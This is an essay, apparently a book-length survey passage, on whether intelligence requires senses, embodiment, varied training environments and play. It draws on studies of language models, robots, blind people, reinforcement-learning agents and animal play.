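This expectation fits the findings of Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by thousands of people on the same scales. Seven of the scales were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a given sense, including smell and the feeling of their own bodies, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a body part, such as the legs or the mouth.

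The table counts the scales on which there was no clear evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images? | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained on text alone did fairly well on the general scales but never reached the human standard on any scale for a sense or a body part. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn that flowers are pleasant from sentences about people enjoying them, but that language contains less information about the scent and the silky feel of the petals. They suggest that the results on actions may have been especially poor because people rarely describe such things, or because knowing about them depends more on having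 a body.

Training on pictures seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on scales closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Google's Gemini and PaLM, the figure was only 26 per cent. GPT-4 was also newer than GPT-3.5 and differed in other ways, so pictures may not explain all of the improvement. Gemini had also learned from pictures, but it did not reach the human standard on any sense.

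Although GPT-4 had no skin or hands, its ratings for touch, and for actions with the hands and arms, even matched individuals' ratings more closely than those individuals' ratings matched one another. This may be because a model's ratings resemble an average of many people's opinions, and an average is usually closer to each person's opinion than another single person's is. The result still counts against the idea that only a creature with hands could know how people use them.

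The ratings measure how human-like a model's concepts are, which matters less for other kinds of intelligence. A model could misjudge how much people associate a word with their legs and still be very good at chemistry. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. The study is most useful for showing which human knowledge is hard to learn from text, and is weak evidence about how capable a system without senses can become.

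### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind also have to learn about colour mostly from other people's words. The philosopher John Locke thought they might pick up isolated facts but could never understand colour. Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, has tested what they know about it.

In *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (2019), Bedny and colleagues asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people how similar verbs were in meaning. Both groups made much the same distinctions between ways of looking, such as peeking and staring, and between ways of giving off light. Blind people know that things sparkle in flashes but glow steadily.

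Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny then tested knowledge of how animals look in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The 20 blind participants largely agreed with the sighted ones about everything except colour. Colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words, so if blind people had learned by memorising descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour.

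Their mistakes suggested that they had worked out the answers from what kind of animal each one was and where it lived. That method works well for texture, since most birds have feathers, but badly for colour, since related birds can be black, white or pink. (Other researchers replied that statistics about which words occur together also carry a good deal of this information.)

*Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding it. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. Both also gave similar explanations and reasoned in the same way about invented objects. Language therefore seems to convey why things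 have colours more reliably than which colours they have, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke thought.

This gives some support to the idea that a text-trained model can understand things it has never sensed. Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. However, blind people have touch, hearing, a body and years of conversation about things they are holding. Their knowledge of colour shows only that a mind can do without one sense for one subject. The only evidence on whether a mind could do without all the senses at once comes from machines.

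### Unpublished physics problems

Theoretical physics is a demanding test because it concerns the physical world and requires long chains of exact reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research problems whose answers nobody had published. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. One problem is to find the width of the main disturbances that form just above a flat plate when a fluid flows over it. The models could write and run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web.

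| Model | Problems solved with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost a little over two dollars each. The researchers first marked several more of them wrong, but then found that the experts' solutions contained errors and Astra's were right.

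None of the three best models learned from text alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on vision, and Claude and Gemini models also work with pictures. It is less clear what DeepSeek's and GLM's models learned from, so their scores don't isolate the effect of text either. DeepSeek's R1, a text-only model from January 2025, is a cleaner example. It solved about 80 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest for American school students. Even the models that work with pictures had nothing like a childhood spent handling objects in a family.

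The problems called for skill with known methods more than for originality. Most contributors altered a calculation they had already published, for instance by changing the number of dimensions of space. The models solved nearly as many problems without web access as with it, although many problems depended on formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But memory alone was not enough. On a problem about black holes, two of the weaker models copied formulas that hold in five dimensions and failed to adapt them to four.

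Models did less well on another test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theoretical assumptions changed. Without tools, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the changed problems. Tools helped four of them complete more problems, but conceptual errors and gaps in the arguments remained.

Chandra and colleagues also think, based on experience and not measurements, that current models have poor taste in problems. When asked to propose new ones, the models dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. When a problem proves too hard, they are not good at finding a related one that is easier and just as interesting. Dreyfus might have taken this as support for his view that a machine without human needs can't tell what matters. A simpler explanation is that developers can automatically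 check a calculation and reward the right answer, but nobody has a quick test for whether a question is interesting.

### Experience at second hand

The best defence of the developmental view is that language models did have a rich environment, but got it second-hand, through text written by people with eyes, hands and childhoods. For example, a cook who burns a finger on a pan might learn to use a cloth and mention it in a recipe. A model that later gives the same advice is drawing on the cook's experience. On this account, the physics results show how much bodily experience people can write down, but provide little evidence about minds with no access to such experience.

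The reply is correct about where most of the information came from. The models learn categories as well as facts from text, because writers have already divided the world into useful kinds of thing, such as handles, tools and poisons.

But this reply greatly weakens the claim that intelligence needs senses and a body. If experience can pass through text, an individual learner can become very capable, at physics for example, without the babyhood that Smith and Gasser recommended or the human-like body that Dreyfus thought essential. The remaining claim is that somebody or something must have dealt with the world and recorded the results.

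A model can learn about the world from data recorded by a machine that has no experience of it. The Othello transformer learned to represent the board from games in which a program chose the moves at random. The rules still determined which moves were possible, so the lists of moves carried information about the board. Similarly, a model could learn about the seasons from a thermometer's printed readings. The data need to depend on the world in the right way. People with bodies are one source of such data, and so far the only one that has led to a broadly capable system.

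The developmental view also remains persuasive for knowledge that nobody has recorded. Nothing written before 1895 describes X-rays, and a model trained only on older text would have needed an experiment to discover them. Text also leaves out much of what people know about moving and handling things, because they can't put it into words. If models depend on inherited experience, they should lack both kinds of knowledge.

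### Where inexperience still shows

The clearest recent test of this comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The firm had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and kept only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten attempts in rooms with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. All three can use pictures, so the test doesn't show what a model could do with text alone.

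| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | Astra succeeded every time, and most models did in most attempts |
| Add a number on an abacus | Astra succeeded every time |
| Fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor | Astra succeeded every time |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | All the models together managed 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
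| Put laundry in a washing machine | No model finished with even one item in the machine |

The other tasks were a chess move, lifting a box onto a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. Astra's total implies it succeeded in 16 to 21 of its 40 attempts at these tasks.

Most people would find the laundry easier than the chess problem. A sock changes shape whenever something touches it. A five-year-old has handled thousands of socks, but few people have described in words how to gather one up. The failures are therefore roughly what we would expect if the argument from inherited experience were right. The conveyor task is less consistent with that argument, since Astra fitted a solid part exactly into place every time. Perhaps rigid objects are easier because a model can calculate where they will go.

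Tests on real robots also show large gaps. Robots' Last Exam is set in workplaces, with jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (28 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation. In a test by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of attempts.

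That figure had been 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were still slow.

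Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed to control robots. This is awkward for the developmental view, because developers usually train the specialised systems on recordings of robots at work, which are closer to bodily experience than text is, and yet models with broad general training have overtaken them. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6 Astra on recordings of robots, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. Before Astra, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller that was already trained.

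How a model gets information while it works also matters. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90 per cent of the time at picking out objects when it acted directly on camera pictures, but only 25 per cent of the time, on an easier test, when it had to choose among ready-made movements using written descriptions. The second method limited its movements as well as its view, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sight. Still, a robot needs current information about the room it is in, however much its controller has read. Even a person raised in rich surroundings would struggle to pick up a cup from a written description.

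It is hard to guess beforehand which senses a task requires. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence taught robots to do both with cameras alone. A person guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the recordings.

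Those robots had a kind of bodily experience, since the recordings came from robots' bodies. Their success suggests that some physical skills still require data from physical action, which supports a modest version of the developmental view. But the learner didn't have to explore, play or grow up to get the data, because people guided the robots' arms.

The remaining failures have causes other than inexperience. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models think slowly, so there are long delays between their commands to a robot, during which a cloth can slip a long way. One test would be to have a person operate the simulated humanoid through the same controls, with the same delays and no sense of touch. If that person also left the laundry on the chair, a lack of childhood experience would be a poor explanation for the models' failure.

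## How varied a training environment must be

Robots that learn from recordings to turn a key fit the view that a learner needs varied experience but not a childhood. If that view is right, a program might get all the experience it needs by playing against itself or solving puzzles that another program generates. But "varied" needs a definition, since a chess program trains on millions of different positions and learns only chess.

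### Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI will soon learn mostly from data it generates by interacting with its surroundings. They think useful human text is running out, and it can't contain a theorem that nobody has proved yet. A fixed recipe for making artificial data won't be enough either, because an improving learner outgrows it. An agent's own experience can keep pace because the agent reaches new situations as it improves.

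Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs. A proof checker is a very limited environment, with nothing to look at and no conversation, but it is always right about whether a step is valid.

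Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions in the same way. If an expert judges a cake recipe only by reading it, the agent can't learn anything that the expert fails to appreciate, but it could learn this from people who eat the cake. People can therefore be part of the environment, as can exam results, costs and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton also mention the hypothesis that a single reward could be enough for broad intelligence, because even a simple goal may require many skills in a complex world. If that is right, the world has to be varied, but the agent doesn't need a long list of tasks.

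Sutton has gone further on his own, denying in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, that imitating people is even a good starting point. He thinks intelligence requires a goal, because a goal makes some actions right and others wrong, and their consequences show which are right. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but that training gives it no way to check whether what it then says was the right thing to say. Sutton concludes that the model has no real knowledge for later experience to build on.

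Patel objected that predicting the next word does have a right answer, and that developers had given language models the goal of solving mathematics problems, with gold-medal results at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that predicting words doesn't influence anything, and that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. But AlphaProof, his own example of learning from experience, also does mathematics, and it too started from human work. Sutton grants that starting with human knowledge need not be bad. His objection is that researchers who did so have always got stuck with it, which is a claim about habits rather than about learning. (Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution is one answer to him.)

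They also disagreed about children. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich: nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about the mechanisms of learning, but squirrels lack much of the knowledge people want from AI, such as medicine or engineering.

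In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the lab aims to build an agent that never stops learning and needs no more power than a human brain, roughly 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders explain what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that the agent must keep correcting. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to understand the problem themselves before they could generate artificial data for the drone, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

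If this is right, no environment that people design beforehand will be varied enough. The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation whenever it failed to match the road. This is a good point about the effort simulation takes, but in making it he concedes that a simplified world can teach skills that work in the real one.

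Sutton says the learner could live entirely on the internet and, for example, get better at routing data, so his ideal environment is not especially sensory or social. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that he told a conference in July 2026 that an agent should develop like a baby, from actions, observations and rewards alone, and that people shouldn't build in even three-dimensional space or the laws of physics. He also admitted that nobody can build his design yet, and that general AI might take 5, 10 or 20 years. Silver is taking a similar approach with his company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Neither effort has yet shown that experience without human data produces broad ability.

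### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how common environments that can produce general intelligence are. Training changes a network in small steps, so the network will become generally intelligent only if a series of small improvements leads there and general intelligence does better in that environment than narrow skill. Ngo's "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments meet both conditions. His "hard paths" hypothesis is that few do, and that most networks will get stuck with narrow skills, even in an environment made up of many separate tasks.

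Ngo took hard paths seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, then Go, then the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence. Each time, they got a program that was good at one game.

Our ancestors became intelligent although nobody designed their surroundings for the purpose, but Ngo thinks this is weak evidence that suitable environments are common. Intelligent life might evolve on every planet with life, or on only one such planet in a billion. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Our existence therefore proves that a suitable environment is possible but is little evidence of how rare such environments are.

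Ngo suggested a thought experiment to get around this. Suppose every animal species had as many brain cells as we do, without the added weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve further. Ngo expected that most species would still never do advanced mathematics, because many live alone, can't handle tools or have little use for language. He listed features of our ancestors' lives that may have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, long childhoods and dexterous fingers. If intelligence required all of these together, engineers could find the combination very hard to reproduce. But nobody can run this experiment, and Ngo noted that even a guess about how chimpanzees would turn out would depend heavily on the human case.

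One critic replied that environments weren't holding AI back, because nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a good simulator and researchers already had more games than their programs could play well. Ngo answered that a different kind of environment might still bring general intelligence much closer. Another reader said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had acquired many human-like concepts just by predicting text. Ngo had thought that progress from training on text alone might level off before it produced reasoning, but he agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had believed.

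He may have conceded too much. Text from the internet is a very unusual environment, because it was written by people, who already have general intelligence, about nearly every subject they know. GPT-3 and its successors show that there is at least one easy path, but it could be a rare one. To find out whether there are others, researchers need to try environments that people haven't already filled with their knowledge.

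### Games and patterns

A board game is one of the barest environments in which a program has learned something impressive. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, began by making random moves, and improved by playing against itself. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so the games became harder as it learned. It beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. Silver and Sutton credit it with discovering strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

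DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never progressed from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Go has more possible positions than the observable universe has atoms, but they all share the same rules and the same goal, so AlphaZero never had to learn anything that would help with another game.

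A cellular automaton is even simpler, because it has no players and nothing to win. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have 2³ = 8 combinations of colours, and a rule gives the new colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules soon produce a blank row or repeating stripes. Others produce something like television static, and a few produce intricate patterns that are neither regular nor random.

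*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) trained language-model networks to predict these patterns, using a different rule for each network, and then tested how well they could learn reasoning problems and predict chess moves. Networks trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on simple ones, but the most chaotic rules often gave poor results too. The useful patterns were hard to predict but still predictable, whereas a network can learn nothing from a blank row and almost nothing from static.

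*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a related benefit for ordinary language models. Models first trained briefly on abstract sequences, such as correctly nested brackets, then needed less text to learn to predict it as well as models without this training. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to remember which brackets are still open, and long sentences require a similar kind of memory. Brackets and coloured cells contain no facts about the world, so these networks must have carried over ways of processing sequences. They still had to learn language from human writing.

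### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming puzzles and learn by solving them. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the programs and checks the answers, so nobody has to supply questions or solutions.

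The same model sets and solves the puzzles, and earns rewards for both. It gets 1 for a correct solution. For setting a puzzle, its basic reward depends on s, the share of its attempts at the puzzle that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise 1 − s

A puzzle that the model always or never solves therefore gets no reward. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model hardly ever solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one that it solves half the time.

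The researchers started with several existing models and tested them on standard mathematics and programming problems written by people. The table gives average scores as percentages. B stands for billions of weights, and the Coder models had extra training on programs before the experiment.

| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
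| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

All five models improved more in mathematics than in programming, although the puzzles were about programs. Models that other researchers had trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. But human-written problems had an advantage within their own subject. A model trained on 484,000 of them, mostly in mathematics, reached 45.8 per cent in mathematics but only 37.2 per cent in programming.

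"Zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. Every model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, which presumably included plenty of mathematics. The largest Coder model began with a lower mathematics score than the middle one and finished with a higher one, so its first score probably understated its mathematical knowledge. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to use existing knowledge. Llama started with less mathematical knowledge and improved much less.

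The most useful results on variety came from removing parts of the method. Qwen2.5-7B reached 32.0 per cent in mathematics when trained only on puzzles about predicting outputs, compared with 38.4 for the full method. Adding puzzles about finding inputs raised the score to 33.3. The full method also shows the model some of its earlier puzzles and asks for something different. Without those examples, the score was 33.1. When the researchers kept the variety but stopped training the model to set better puzzles, it still reached 36.0. Having several kinds of puzzle thus contributed more than getting better at inventing them. Zhao and colleagues ran these comparisons with only one model, so the exact differences may not hold for others.

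### Many tasks and larger worlds

DeepMind's XLand (2021), a simulated three-dimensional playground, offered agents much more to see and do. A program generates both the landscape and the game. In one game, an agent may have to stand near a yellow ball, and in another, keep out of an opponent's sight. Each agent in the final generation trained for about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, which combined roughly 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. The training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

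These agents could make progress in games they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. In an unfamiliar game, they often moved objects around until something earned a reward. They had learned from scratch, without human text, but their abilities were limited to moving around and handling simple objects in XLand.

DeepMind's later adaptive agent (2023) had a memory of its recent attempts. Over several tries at new tasks in XLand, it improved about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and more training tasks. It had therefore learned from varied tasks how to find out what a new one required, which AlphaZero never had to do because it was given the rules of each game.

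Variety can also improve the learning rule itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), DeepMind researchers let many agents learn in different games while an outer program adjusted their learning rule based on how well they later performed. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed rules designed by people and also worked well in games not used to discover it. A rule discovered on 103 environments did better still on several other tests. The outer program plays a role similar to the one Dupoux and colleagues gave to evolution, but the agents start with no special equipment for seeing or moving.

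Variety helps language models too, as Zeng and colleagues found, but training in a single domain can make an agent worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* compared training environments to find out which ones avoid this. Agents coped better with new domains if their training had given them more information to sort through at each step and had required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions also helped, probably because the agents had to learn what to ignore. Realism mattered less than these features. Agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained in a more realistic household.

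*What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes an experiment at Harvard's Kempner Institute that set no tasks and gave no rewards. Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues let simple agents evolve on a grid, where the agents had to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Each agent had a small neural network for a brain, and these networks changed only through random mutations from parent to offspring. The researchers varied what the agents could sense and how large their world was. The largest worlds held tens of thousands of agents and ran for millions of time steps.

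In worlds where food was far from water, agents with better senses, such as a compass, reliably evolved to make long journeys between the two. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to fight over resources. Larger worlds were more stable than small ones, where useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or the spread of a harmful mutation.

This is weaker evidence for the value of a big world and rich senses than it first appears. Walsman thinks size helped because a larger population is less likely to die out before a useful behaviour becomes established. On this account, a larger world needn't be more interesting for each agent to help evolution. The compass helped because the agents had to travel in a consistent direction, so it is evidence for the value of information that a task requires rather than of sensory detail in general. Walsman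 doesn't know whether something like an octopus would need an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one.

### What an agent that can reach many goals must have learned

These experiments change the environment and look at what the learner gains. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead consider an agent that can already reach many goals, and prove that it must have learned a model of its environment.

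*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for very different things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues define it precisely as any estimate, with error within a known limit, of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

The proof works by offering the agent bets and watching which side it takes. Suppose someone wants to know the probability p that a push will open a sticky door. They give a robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times, returning to it each time, and getting it to open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move must show which outcome it is aiming for, with a step left for "at most r" or right for "more than r".

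If r is 0, a sensible robot steps right, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. If r is 100, it steps left, because the door can't open more than 100 times in 100 pushes. Somewhere in between, it must switch. If p is 0.3, the door is slightly more likely than not to open more than 29 times, but slightly less likely than not to open more than 30 times, so the best robot switches at r = 30. Someone who sees it switch there can divide 30 by 100 to get 0.3. The probability can therefore be worked out from the robot's choices, whether or not anyone programmed it to make predictions. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

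Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

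The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must also see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. It shows that agents must still learn about their environment even if they choose at random, though the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below one half. It also proves a version for agents that can reach far fewer goals.

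An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that it need not have such a model, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is.

The method for recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those with longer records could reach goals that took more steps. As the agents improved, the recovered model became more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the conditions of the theorem.

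Richens and colleagues argue that abilities such as planning and imagination could have evolved through navigation alone, without the complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies that some theories credit, if an animal had to succeed at many goals without practice. But the theorem shows only that a capable agent has the information that planning requires. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan.

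The theorem is also compatible with the view that rich environments matter. A model of a simple world is itself simple, and the one in the experiment had at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. To reach many goals in a hospital, an agent has to learn how a hospital works, from experience there, from text or from its makers. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge of causes than reaching new goals in the same one. An agent that reaches every goal in one environment may therefore still fail in another.

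### Tasks, structure and detail

Of the three kinds of richness, variety of tasks has the best experimental support. Cobbe and colleagues changed the number of game levels, Zeng and colleagues the number of kinds of problem, and Zhao and colleagues the kinds of puzzle, and in each case more variety made the learner better at something new. The numbers are hard to compare across studies, because ten thousand levels of a single game may differ less from one another than three kinds of puzzle do. The number of tasks an AI needs therefore depends on how different they are.

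Varied tasks can't help if there is nothing in them to learn, as with a billion different puzzles whose answers are random. The work on cellular automata suggests that structured patterns can help even without ordinary tasks, as long as predicting them requires methods that are useful elsewhere. Human text has an unusual amount of such structure, which may explain why models trained to predict it can do so many more kinds of things than AlphaZero.

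Sensory detail has the weakest support as a general requirement. Better senses helped the Kempner agents find water, but training on the puzzle game Sokoban prepared language-model agents for a science laboratory better than training in a realistic household did. Extra detail, whether visual or not, seems to help when it contains information the task requires or when the learner has to practise ignoring it.

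Variety may still not be enough without human knowledge. XLand's agents learned from scratch and could handle new games, but they never learned to read, do arithmetic or plan a meal, because nothing in XLand required it. The systems that can do these things started with human text, so Ngo's question remains open for environments that don't contain human knowledge.

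## Whether artificial learners need play and curiosity

In most of the experiments on varied tasks, people or programs chose what the learner would do next, whereas a child at play finds things to do without instructions. On the developmental view, a growing mind needs play as well as senses and company. An artificial learner might also need to play, or it might need only something that play provides, such as practice or new information. Knowing how play benefits animals would help settle this, but biologists are unsure what it does for them.

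*How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Himmler, 2014) uses a definition of play from the animal behaviour researcher Gordon Burghardt. Play is voluntary and not fully useful in the situation where it happens. Animals repeat it with variations, it differs in form from the serious behaviour it resembles, and it appears in healthy animals that aren't under stress. By this definition, some turtles, wasps and octopuses play, though Burghardt noticed it in the turtles only after speeding up his film. But researchers have found play in only five of about thirty phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom. House mice hardly play, yet they can learn a rule and then its reverse.

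### Practice, flexibility and social skill

Play can be deadly, so biologists expect it to bring some benefit. In a comment under her blog post *So you think you know why animals play* (2011), the zoologist Lynda Sharpe describes a study of South American fur seals. The researcher saw sea lions catch 26 pups, and 85 per cent of them were playing when caught, although pups spent only 6 per cent of their time playing.

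According to the practice hypothesis, young animals rehearse skills they will need as adults, so a lion cub that pins down her sister is learning to hunt. Under the flexibility hypothesis, also known as training for the unexpected, animals at play put themselves in awkward positions and learn to recover from them. Play might also teach social skills, such as reading a partner's intentions, or strengthen the bonds within a group.

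Sharpe tested the practice and social hypotheses on wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert. One pair in each group produces about 80 per cent of the young, and meerkats fight for that position, so practice at fighting should be valuable. Sharpe spent five years following 45 pups (*So You Think You Know Why Animals Play*, Scientific American). The pups that play-fought most did not become better fighters. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, reports that the eventual winners had played no more, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Play also did not reduce aggression between playmates or keep meerkats in their group for longer.

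Studies of hunting had found much the same. Cats that grew up without toys caught mice as well as cats that had plenty of them, and the most playful grasshopper mice were no better than others at catching crickets. In some species, though, play is correlated with success. Brown bear cubs that play more are more likely to survive to independence, even after researchers control for food supply and the condition of cub and mother. But the cubs were not randomly assigned to play more or less, so playful cubs might survive more often because of some other advantage.

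Sharpe concluded that play is unlikely to serve the purposes she tested in any mammal. This goes too far, because even her least playful meerkat pups played sometimes. She could test whether more play was better than less, but not whether meerkats need to play at all. Researchers have tested whether rats need to play by preventing them from playing.

### Rats without playmates

Rats that grow up alone become more anxious, overreact to harmless contact, fail to back down before a dominant rat and do worse on some learning tasks. But these rats lack company as well as play, so experimenters in the 1970s tried to separate the two effects by giving isolated young rats a companion for an hour a day, about as long as young rats normally spend playing. Pellis and colleagues report that the hour prevented many of the problems when the companion was another young rat, but not when it was an adult,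 which would sniff, groom and huddle with the young rat rather than play.

Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, prevented play without isolating the rats. They divided cages with a clear barrier full of holes, so two young rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other but not wrestle. As adults, males from the divided cages showed less sexual behaviour than normal, were more aggressive and spent more time near other rats. Females showed none of these changes. Preventing play did not affect memory for objects or recognition of other rats in either sex.

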